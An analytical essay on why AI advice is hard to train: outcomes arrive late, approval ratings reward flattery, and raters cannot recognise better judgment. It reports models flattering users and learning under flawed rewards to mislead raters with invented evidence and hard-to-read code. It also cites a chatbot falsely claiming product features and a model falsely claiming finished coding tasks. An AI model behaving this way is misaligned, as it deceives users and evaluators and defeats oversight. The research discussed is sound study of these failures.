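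Kahneman and Klein also found that expertise is usually patchy within a profession. Auditors are good with hard data such as accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A social worker who has advised hundreds of families might be excellent at predicting which ones will quarrel over money, because she hears about it within weeks, but poor at predicting who will regret resigning, because she has closed the file by then. Kahneman and Klein stress that people can't tell from the feel of an intuition whether skill produced it, so she can't use her confidence to tell which predictions to trust.

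These findings are about people, and a language model can study far more cases than a person can. But no learner can pick up a regularity that its feedback doesn't contain. Learning is still possible when feedback is noisy. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment, even though good players often lose a hand, because better bets win more over many hands. Whether advice is like poker in this way depends on how many outcomes of advice a developer sees.

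### What it costs to average out luck

People find it hard to ignore luck even when they know about it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to rate a series of decisions. In one case, a physician chose to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision higher when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions.

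Computing a reward from outcomes automatically repeats this mistake. If the woman resigns and her father recovers some of his strength, the reward reinforces the advice, but not if he has a stroke. This luck doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, so it should only make training less efficient, as in the earlier calculations on noise.

Suppose one adviser's advice turns out well 60% of the time and another's 55% of the time, on similar cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

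$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left(0.60\times 0.40+0.55\times 0.45\right)}{(0.60-0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

cases from each adviser. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the second bracket from how much luck varies the results. An adviser who sees 150 people a year would need a decade to collect that many cases. Large differences are much easier to detect, and telling 80% from 55% takes only about 50 cases each.

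*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Its developer could quickly find a few thousand people facing a similar choice, though they would have to agree to report back. Training can also add up weak evidence from many cases, so it doesn't have to pass a significance test before each update. For a widely used model, money and cooperation could therefore overcome the problem of luck, but the delay is harder to overcome. If outcomes take five years, so does the first correction, however many people take part, and in the meantime developers will have trained many new models on something else.

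Outcomes can also mislead even when there are many cases. Suppose a chatbot advises homeowners to cancel their fire insurance, and one house in 300 burns down each year. After a year, 299 of every 300 people who took the advice have saved the premium. A reward based only on whether each person came out ahead would reinforce this terrible advice 299 times for each time it discouraged it. The developer would have to record how much each person lost and keep tracking outcomes long enough to include the rare fires.

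### Approval in place of outcomes

The outcome isn't available when developers need a reward for training, so they use a proxy, usually a paid rater's preference or a user's thumbs-up given soon after the reply appears. This proxy measures how the advice feels before anyone has acted on it.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

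Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on Simon Willison's blog, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

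This is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own product. Several changes could have been to blame, and the company hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward. But the sequence closely matches the worry about approval, since users' ratings conflicted with experienced testers' judgment. The episode is weaker evidence that damage to judgment stays hidden. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the flattery was blatant and hundreds of millions of people were using the model, though a milder shift might not have stood out.

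Ratings from everyday use show a similar tension. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, in which the user could come away with false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Some users also sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that regret. However, the study doesn't show how often people who approved of a reply regretted it later, and people who rate conversations may differ from those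 who don't.

### What flattering advice does to people

If flattery earns approval but does no harm, rewarding approval is a minor problem. Several experiments have tested whether flattery does harm, and their results are mixed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer at fault in every post. Replies from the 11 language models tested supported the writer in 51% of these cases on average. In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a critical version. They were also about half a point less willing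 to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality and were more likely to want to use the model again.

The size of these effects depends on the comparison. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was not a neutral baseline, and the experiment had no group without a chatbot. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. The experiment also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not whether they ever apologized.

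*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood and were more willing to follow its advice than those who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Another 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

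Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the worry. They gave 1,500 people a mix of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how to update a probability. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite. The chatbot seems to have raised enough points people hadn't considered to outweigh its bias toward agreeing with them.

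When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people moved away from their leanings less, and they also found it less useful and less enjoyable. In the three-week project's final study, by contrast, a majority chose flattery. The two results are compatible because the alternatives in that study were a neutral chatbot and a challenging one, while here the alternative was a chatbot that already flattered. People may like a moderate amount of agreement and dislike more. If so, training on approval would make a model more agreeable only up to that point, which is less worrying than an increase without limit.

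Whether that amount is harmful probably depends on the decision. Someone who has fallen out with her brother has much more pride at stake than someone choosing an investment, and the woman's question lies somewhere in between. It might take five years to find out whether she chose well, and none of these experiments runs for nearly that long. Even *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot daily, followed them for only five days. Repeated use did more than personalization to make participants feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful, so a rating at the end of one conversation would miss any such change.

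### Showing raters how it turned out

If raters judge too early, a developer could show them the outcome before they rate. Real outcomes take too long, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them.

In Liang and colleagues' main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, and only the chatbot can see a table of their features. Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys one without it. If she buys one that has it, her score is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gives 0.8. They call this score true utility. During training, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

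When the simulated customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the customer instead rated it after learning whether the purchase met her needs, satisfaction and utility rose together. The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people.

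| When training collected the rating | Rating after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings people gave at the end of the conversation were too similar to tell the two chatbots apart, and the difference appeared only once people knew what they had bought.

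Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating depends on how well the customer expects things to go, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making her too optimistic. The chatbot's promises don't affect the predictions of a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation, so Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes.

This argument addresses only one kind of Goodhart effect. The policy no longer gains by exaggerating, but it can still learn the simulator's errors. If employers in the simulator always take back carers who resign, a policy trained on its outcomes will learn to recommend resigning. This hardly matters in the shopping task, because the simulator only has to look up whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated situations would need more than their simple method.

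### Forecasting as the intermediate case

Forecasting is much like judgment because a forecaster has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, with no procedure that settles the answer. But unlike most advice, a forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. If a forecaster estimates how likely the woman's father is to need full-time care within twelve months, we will know in a year whether he did.

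Forecasters answer such questions with probabilities, and the Brier score grades them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the model's honest estimate is 70%. If it says 0.7, it expects to score

$$0.7\times(1-0.7)^2+0.3\times(0-0.7)^2=0.063+0.147=0.21.$$

If it claims certainty instead, it scores 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, for an expected score of 0.30. Hedging at 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes $p$ and says $q$ expects to score $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. She can't change the second term, which comes from chance, but the first is smallest when $q=p$. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best expected score. An approval rating is not proper, because a confident reply may please people more than an honest one.

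Even with proper scoring, it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, it takes about 660 independent questions to show that a forecaster who says 80% does worse than one who says 70%, at the same significance and power as before. Public prediction markets, where people bet on future events, settle thousands of questions, many within weeks.

Researchers have begun to train language models this way. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on settled questions from a prediction market. It forecast about as accurately as o1, a much larger OpenAI model, and its probabilities matched the actual frequencies better. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, published at the end of 2025, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter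 model on questions generated automatically from news reports. It matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025, and the improvement in its probabilities carried over to other kinds of test. So a skill that looks much like judgment can improve under reward when the outcomes become known and the forecasts are scored honestly.

Even questions with definite answers can be a poor proxy for judgment if a developer trains on them too early. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by the end of the year, and 30 of the events will. By the end of June, perhaps 15 have happened, and only those questions have answers, all of them yes. A model trained on them would learn to predict that every event will happen. The developer can avoid this by waiting until the end of the year, when all 100 questions have answers.

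Forecasting also omits much of what the woman needs. Forecasters can estimate how likely her father is to need full-time care, but not how much a year of his comfort should count against a year of her pension. They can't be scored on questions that nobody will ever settle, such as whether he would have felt abandoned, and the questions that can be settled within a few months may not be the ones that matter most to her. She most wants to compare her life if she resigns with her life if she stays, but only the forecast for the option she chooses can be checked against what happens.

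### Old cases in place of waiting

A developer who doesn't want to wait five years could also test the method on records of people who faced the same choice years ago and whose outcomes are known, which is called backtesting. Backtesting works well for forecasting if the model's training data doesn't include the outcomes. For advice, censoring is a problem because each record shows only what happened after the option that person chose, and people who resign differ from people who stay.

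Suppose a developer finds 200 such people, half of whom resigned, and asks whether they are content.

| | Resigned and content | Stayed and content |
|---|---|---|
| Had savings | 64 of 80 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Had no savings | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Everyone | 70 of 100 (70%) | 49 of 100 (49%) |

Among people with savings, those who stayed did slightly better than those who resigned, and the same is true among people without savings. Those who resigned seem much happier overall only because people with savings were happier either way and more likely to resign. A model trained on the totals would advise everyone to resign. A developer who knew about the savings could correct for them, but the records may not show how close each person was to her father or how much she disliked her job.

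Simulators have a related problem. Checking whether a simulator predicts carers' lives correctly requires comparing it with their actual lives, which means waiting or relying on old records. A simulator does remove the wait where the rules are known. The woman's pension scheme has published rules, so a calculator can show today what she would receive at 67 under each choice, as long as the rules don't change. Simulation can therefore replace waiting for the parts of her question that were already close to verifiable. For the rest, it moves the uncertainty from the advice into the simulator, where a policy can exploit it.

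### When the most direct feedback is the harm

Randomly advising some people to resign and others to stay would solve the censoring problem, because the two groups would then differ only by chance. Medical researchers run trials of this kind. But a developer that did this with the woman's question would give some people life-changing advice with no reason to believe it was right for them.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but patients may die if it fails. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does to people. The note also applies the trade-off to making money. A developer could train an AI system on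 the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a whole company, getting more direct feedback at each step but gradually taking on more risk.

The note argues that research on making AI systems safe may have no such staircase. Nobody can test whether a method controls a superintelligent system by deploying one and adjusting its weights after a catastrophe, so waiting for the outcome is no remedy. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which makes approval the proxy again.

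Medicine partly avoids this problem by starting with small doses. Developers can also test safety methods on weaker systems, where failures do limited damage, and try new ways of giving advice on questions where mistakes are easy to undo. How much this helps depends on whether results from the small cases hold in the large ones. The note's main question is whether any tasks in safety research give feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. It suggests that people who answer this differently may also disagree about how much anyone can learn from work on present systems about systems more capable than people.

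## Raters below the level they are asked to judge

When outcomes arrive too late to train on, developers rely on people to rate models' answers. But developers also want models to give better advice than those raters could. The raters then have to recognize better judgment than their own, and it isn't obvious that anyone can.

### Plato's doctor

Plato wrote about this problem some 2,400 years ago. In the *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance is a "science of science" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1927 translation), meaning knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Such knowledge sounds useful because people who had it could find out who understands what, assign each task to someone who understands it, and run their houses and cities without error.

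Socrates doubts that this general knowledge would let people identify real experts. To tell a real doctor from an impostor, an examiner would have to test the man on health and disease, checking whether what he says about patients is true and whether he treats them correctly. Socrates concludes that "nobody at all, it would seem, but a doctor" could do this. He later allows a smaller benefit, that people with this general knowledge may be better at testing others in subjects they have learned themselves.

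A sensible rater who knows nothing about Parkinson's disease is in the examiner's position when a reply tells the woman how her father's illness will probably develop. The developer can hire a neurologist to check the prognosis. To check how the reply weighs her father's comfort against her pension, the developer would need people who are good at such weighing, and choosing them would take some of the same ability.

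Plato's argument is too strong as an account of how people choose doctors, because people with no medical training can notice whose patients recover. Anyone can likewise compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather. A track record lets people recognize a skill they don't have. But it requires results that people can see and attribute to the adviser, and for advice like the woman's, such results are late, noisy or missing. Poor feedback therefore makes it harder both to find good raters and to train the model directly.

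### When checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, took a more hopeful view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He therefore planned for AI systems to do most of the work of alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems behave as people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating that work.

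His most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree 77% of the time would still each reject about 46% of the papers the other accepted. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard. Two committees that both admired long proofs would agree more often without being better judges of research.

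Leike himself gives exceptions. Buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label lists, and the market is full of poor products. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he limits the claim to the cases he cares about, academic research and alignment research in particular.

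Critics object that the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one rests on problems like Sudoku and mathematical proof, which come to mind because their solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a one-line program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it stops. A computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors.

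A buyer can often avoid this difficulty by demanding evidence. If the seller supplies the two primes, the buyer can easily check the product, and a buyer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Sudoku and proofs are safe cases because the finished work contains this evidence. A finished sudoku is correct if every row, column and box contains each digit once, and a complete formal proof contains every step the checker needs.

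A reply to the woman can include some evidence of this kind, such as the text of a pension rule, but a quotation can't show that the reply covers everything important. If her region pays an allowance to carers and the reply doesn't mention it, a rater who has never heard of the allowance will think the reply is complete. Once someone points out the omission, the rater can confirm it in a minute, but establishing that nothing else is missing is much harder. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems expose each other's errors to a human judge, depend on the judge being able to confirm errors quickly once they are pointed out.

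*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay about a disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that if checking solutions is generally easy, then delegating work is viable almost everywhere. The essay examines this using ordinary purchases such as a keyboard and a refrigerator. Shoppers can easily tell that a refrigerator is cold, but they would need more skill to notice a design fault that will break it in six years. A manufacturer that competes only on what shoppers notice has little reason to prevent that fault.

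Training adds the same kind of pressure. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another statement of Leike's plan, argues that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them, so evaluation loses its advantage over generation when Goodhart effects are the main problem. Another commenter replies that nobody knows how big a problem Goodhart effects are for alignment research. Leike accepts that adversarially constructed work may be much harder to evaluate, and that evaluation may lose its advantage without feedback from the real world. For example, if a program may be too dangerous for reviewers to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Leike still thinks optimizing an imperfect measure can be useful for a while.

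He also has a good reply to the view that people can't evaluate alignment research at all. If that were true, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else of the solution. So the difficulty also applies to human research, and any field that makes progress has presumably found some way to recognize good work.

### Which errors survive training

Suppose raters catch some kinds of error more often than others, and a policy writes 1,000 replies to people in the woman's position. Of these, 700 are sound, 100 misstate a pension rule, 100 ignore the father's wishes, and 100 leave out how hard it can be to find work again after years of caring.

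Raters approve 80% of the sound replies, half of the replies that ignore the father, and only 10% of the replies with a wrong pension rule, which they usually notice. But they approve 90% of the replies with the omission, because few raters think of the problem and leaving it out makes the reply more encouraging. In this simple stand-in for training, the mix of replies in each round matches the mix that raters approved in the round before.

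| Rounds of training | Replies that raters approve | Replies with an error | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | 85% |
| 10 | 83% | 32% | over 99% |
| 20 | 86% | 60% | over 99% |

Training helps at first because it removes errors that raters notice. By round 3, most of the remaining errors are omissions. After that, omissions become more common, and the replies become worse than at the start while approval keeps rising. A developer who asked the same raters to check the final model would get the best ratings so far.

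The result depends on raters liking the omission. If they merely failed to notice it and approved those replies 80% of the time, the same rate as sound replies, the omission would level off at one reply in eight. Blind spots alone concentrate the remaining errors where raters are weakest, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. Errors become more common only if raters also prefer them or the policy can produce them more easily than sound replies.

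The same calculation applies to a test suite that misses some kinds of bugs, though adding a test is easier than teaching raters to notice an omission.

### People rating answers with known mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human raters. They used two tasks with known answers so they could check the raters' judgments as well as the model's work. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS benchmark, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

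The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests they wrote themselves, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

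Human raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

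| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

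The raters' comments and the models' answers suggest how the trained models misled the raters. Before training, an argument for a wrong option might start by defending A and finish by defending B. After training, arguments were more consistent and supported wrong options with convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the rater's checks caught errors in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but not in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

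When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. One of the affected tasks was programming, so even a verifiable skill loses much of its protection against Goodhart effects when hurried people check the work. The raters' main handicap was time, since QuALITY's correct answers came from people who read the same passages without a time limit. A developer could fix that by paying for more hours, but this wouldn't help raters who lack the knowledge or judgment to recognize a better answer.

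Later work has cast serious doubt on how the trained models came to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on a forum post about the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, also asked the AI model Fable 5 to search the code. It reported truncated inputs and possible bugs in the training algorithm, but the commenter had not checked these findings.

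Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but their critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF did so here. The raters' mistakes still show that people with limited time and a reason to be accurate can become worse at judging after a policy exploits a bad reward. However, the percentages in the table shouldn't be used to estimate how often a sound training setup would produce such a policy.

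The experiment also can't show whether more capable raters would have resisted, because it didn't vary their ability. Wang's arithmetic experiment suggests they might have, since the more accurate AI judges suffered less damage.

### Persuasion and rating

A policy can exploit raters' weaknesses only if its answers can sway them, and by 2026 language models could clearly produce such answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters.

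The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI also influenced behavior more, raising more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did.

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts matched an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. This makes it less likely that the AI won through special insight into human psychology. It also suggests that raters may score long, dense answers too highly. A rater who has three minutes for a reply with forty claims can check only a few of them, and may take the number of claims as a sign of thoroughness.

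But the study measured persuasion, which is different from rating. The AI systems were trying to persuade people, while a policy in training may have no such instruction. A rater can consult sources, compare two replies, or apply a standard that doesn't depend on feeling convinced. Being persuaded by true, relevant information isn't a mistake either. A reply that persuades the woman to ask about unpaid leave before she resigns may be both more persuasive and better than one that doesn't. The experts in the study did the persuading, so the study can't show whether experts would be harder to fool as raters.

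The study does show that current models can easily produce persuasive answers, so a reward for persuading raters will have many such answers to reinforce.

### Fuzzy tasks and unfamiliar errors

Raters can judge well even when they can't explain their standards, as with the photograph of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues think the same is true of writing, and that models already write well because readers can give a reliable training signal.

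The judgment of 19th-century physicists was systematically wrong about light. They widely believed that it travels through an invisible medium called the ether, although they had no evidence for this. Experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop the idea. Physicists corrected this mistake because they could test their ideas. Researchers correct mistakes less well in fields with weaker tests, such as psychology.

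Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a similar distinction between kinds of AI research. He argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary experimental science, though this is harder than checking whether a score went up. Conceptual research is harder still to evaluate, because much of the checking consists of people thinking about it, which he considers a relatively weak method.

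Some qualities of advice are easier to judge than others. Most people can probably tell whether a reply to the woman is cold or confusing, much as they can recognize a bus. Judging whether it gives the right weight to a regret she may feel in ten years is closer to judging conceptual research, since raters can do little except think about it. Rewarding a model for high ratings could therefore improve its tone while it gets worse at weighing reasons, and the better tone would make the decline harder to notice.

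Human advisers also make mistakes that other people miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes by AI systems doing safety research to be harder to catch. They think, for example, that these systems face more pressure than human researchers to win reviewers' approval.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An AI doing research might put a test of whether another model is scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a human reviewer may not think to check for it. People can misjudge advice in a similar way. They learn to treat a pension rule's number as a sign of care because a human adviser who cites it has usually looked it up, but a language model can write the number without looking anything up.

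A very capable system might also justify its conclusions with concepts that its reviewers don't have, so they couldn't follow its arguments. AI systems can produce more work than people can read carefully. Copies of one model share their training and so may share their errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose ten reports each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. The woman would face this problem if she asked the same chatbot ten times and treated the matching answers as ten independent opinions.

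These arguments are predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones. They also acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, and anyone can expose such a claim by running the code. Some of their reasons could also make AI errors easier to catch, since an unfamiliar mistake may stand out because no competent person would make it.

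### Research authors as reviewers

Experts can still catch failures in work that looks finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

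This counts against the idea that people are already unable to judge what frontier models produce. The tasks were open-ended, so the authors couldn't check a number against an answer key. But they had worked on the same questions themselves, which made them unusually well placed to judge, like Plato's doctor testing another doctor. Raters hired to compare advice on hundreds of different subjects rarely know any of them that well.

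We also can't estimate from two rejections how many bad papers such reviewers would accept. A reviewer who rejected everything would have done equally well here, so a proper test would also include good papers. And these agents had not trained on the authors' approval. After many rounds of such training, the remaining flaws would be ones the authors tended to miss.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this with tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people find hard. Non-experts could rate the work, and experts could then check their ratings. A pension specialist could show which errors about the woman's pension ordinary raters miss, and whether training makes those errors more common. To do the same for how her father's comfort is weighed against her savings, researchers would first have to agree on who the experts are.

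## Disagreement about what good judgment is

People who rate the same advice often give it different scores, and why they differ matters for training. Sometimes the difference is random noise, as when a rater who gives a reply 7 on Monday would have given it 5 on Friday. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by only 0.2, so a developer can solve the problem by paying for more ratings.

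Differences in skill don't average out like this. If a reply to the woman misstates a pension rule, a pension specialist may give it a 2 while everyone else gives it an 8. The average is 5 if the specialist is joined by one other rater, but 7.7 if joined by 19. Hiring more non-specialists moves the score further from what the reply deserves.

Raters who have noticed everything in the reply can still disagree because their values differ. A rater who believes that children owe their parents care might give 9 to a reply urging the woman to resign, while a rater who thinks she owes nobody her career might give it 2. The average is 6.9 if 70% of the raters believe in the duty and 4.1 if only 30% do. Collecting more ratings makes either average more precise but doesn't help the developer decide which panel to hire.

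### How often experts agree

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal essays, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, a single professor's grade reached 0.58 and the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The standard formula for averaging predicts exactly this gain:

$$\frac{17\times 0.58}{1+16\times 0.58}\approx 0.96.$$

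High reliability means only that another panel of the same kind would produce nearly the same average. Averaging doesn't remove habits the whole panel shares, and Nagl cites findings that grades rise with an essay's length and with legible handwriting.

In a German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams on a 0-to-18 scale. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. People agree more on narrower questions. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), attorneys who checked 341 rubric items matched the majority verdict on 83.4% of them. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that splitting legal answers into separate points improved reviewers' agreement about correctness by 11%.

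*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

Psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies about mental health on eight qualities. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality.

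Agreement can also vary within one kind of advice. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the person and 0.69 on how much it offered a new way of seeing the situation. It was only 0.40 on how much the reply endorsed the person's own view, the quality that matters most for detecting flattery.

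The nearest figure for moral questions is for the quality of arguments in general. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports correlations of 0.43 to 0.55 between experts' rankings of argument quality, which means that, ignoring ties, two experts put about 71% to 77% of pairs of arguments in the same order. These studies use different statistics, so we can't use their figures to rank law, medicine and morality by how much experts disagree.

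### What lies behind the disagreement

An agreement rate doesn't show whether noise, skill or values caused the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' general leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% combines stable differences in how physicians react to particular cases with momentary slips, and the data can't separate the two because each physician judged each case only once.

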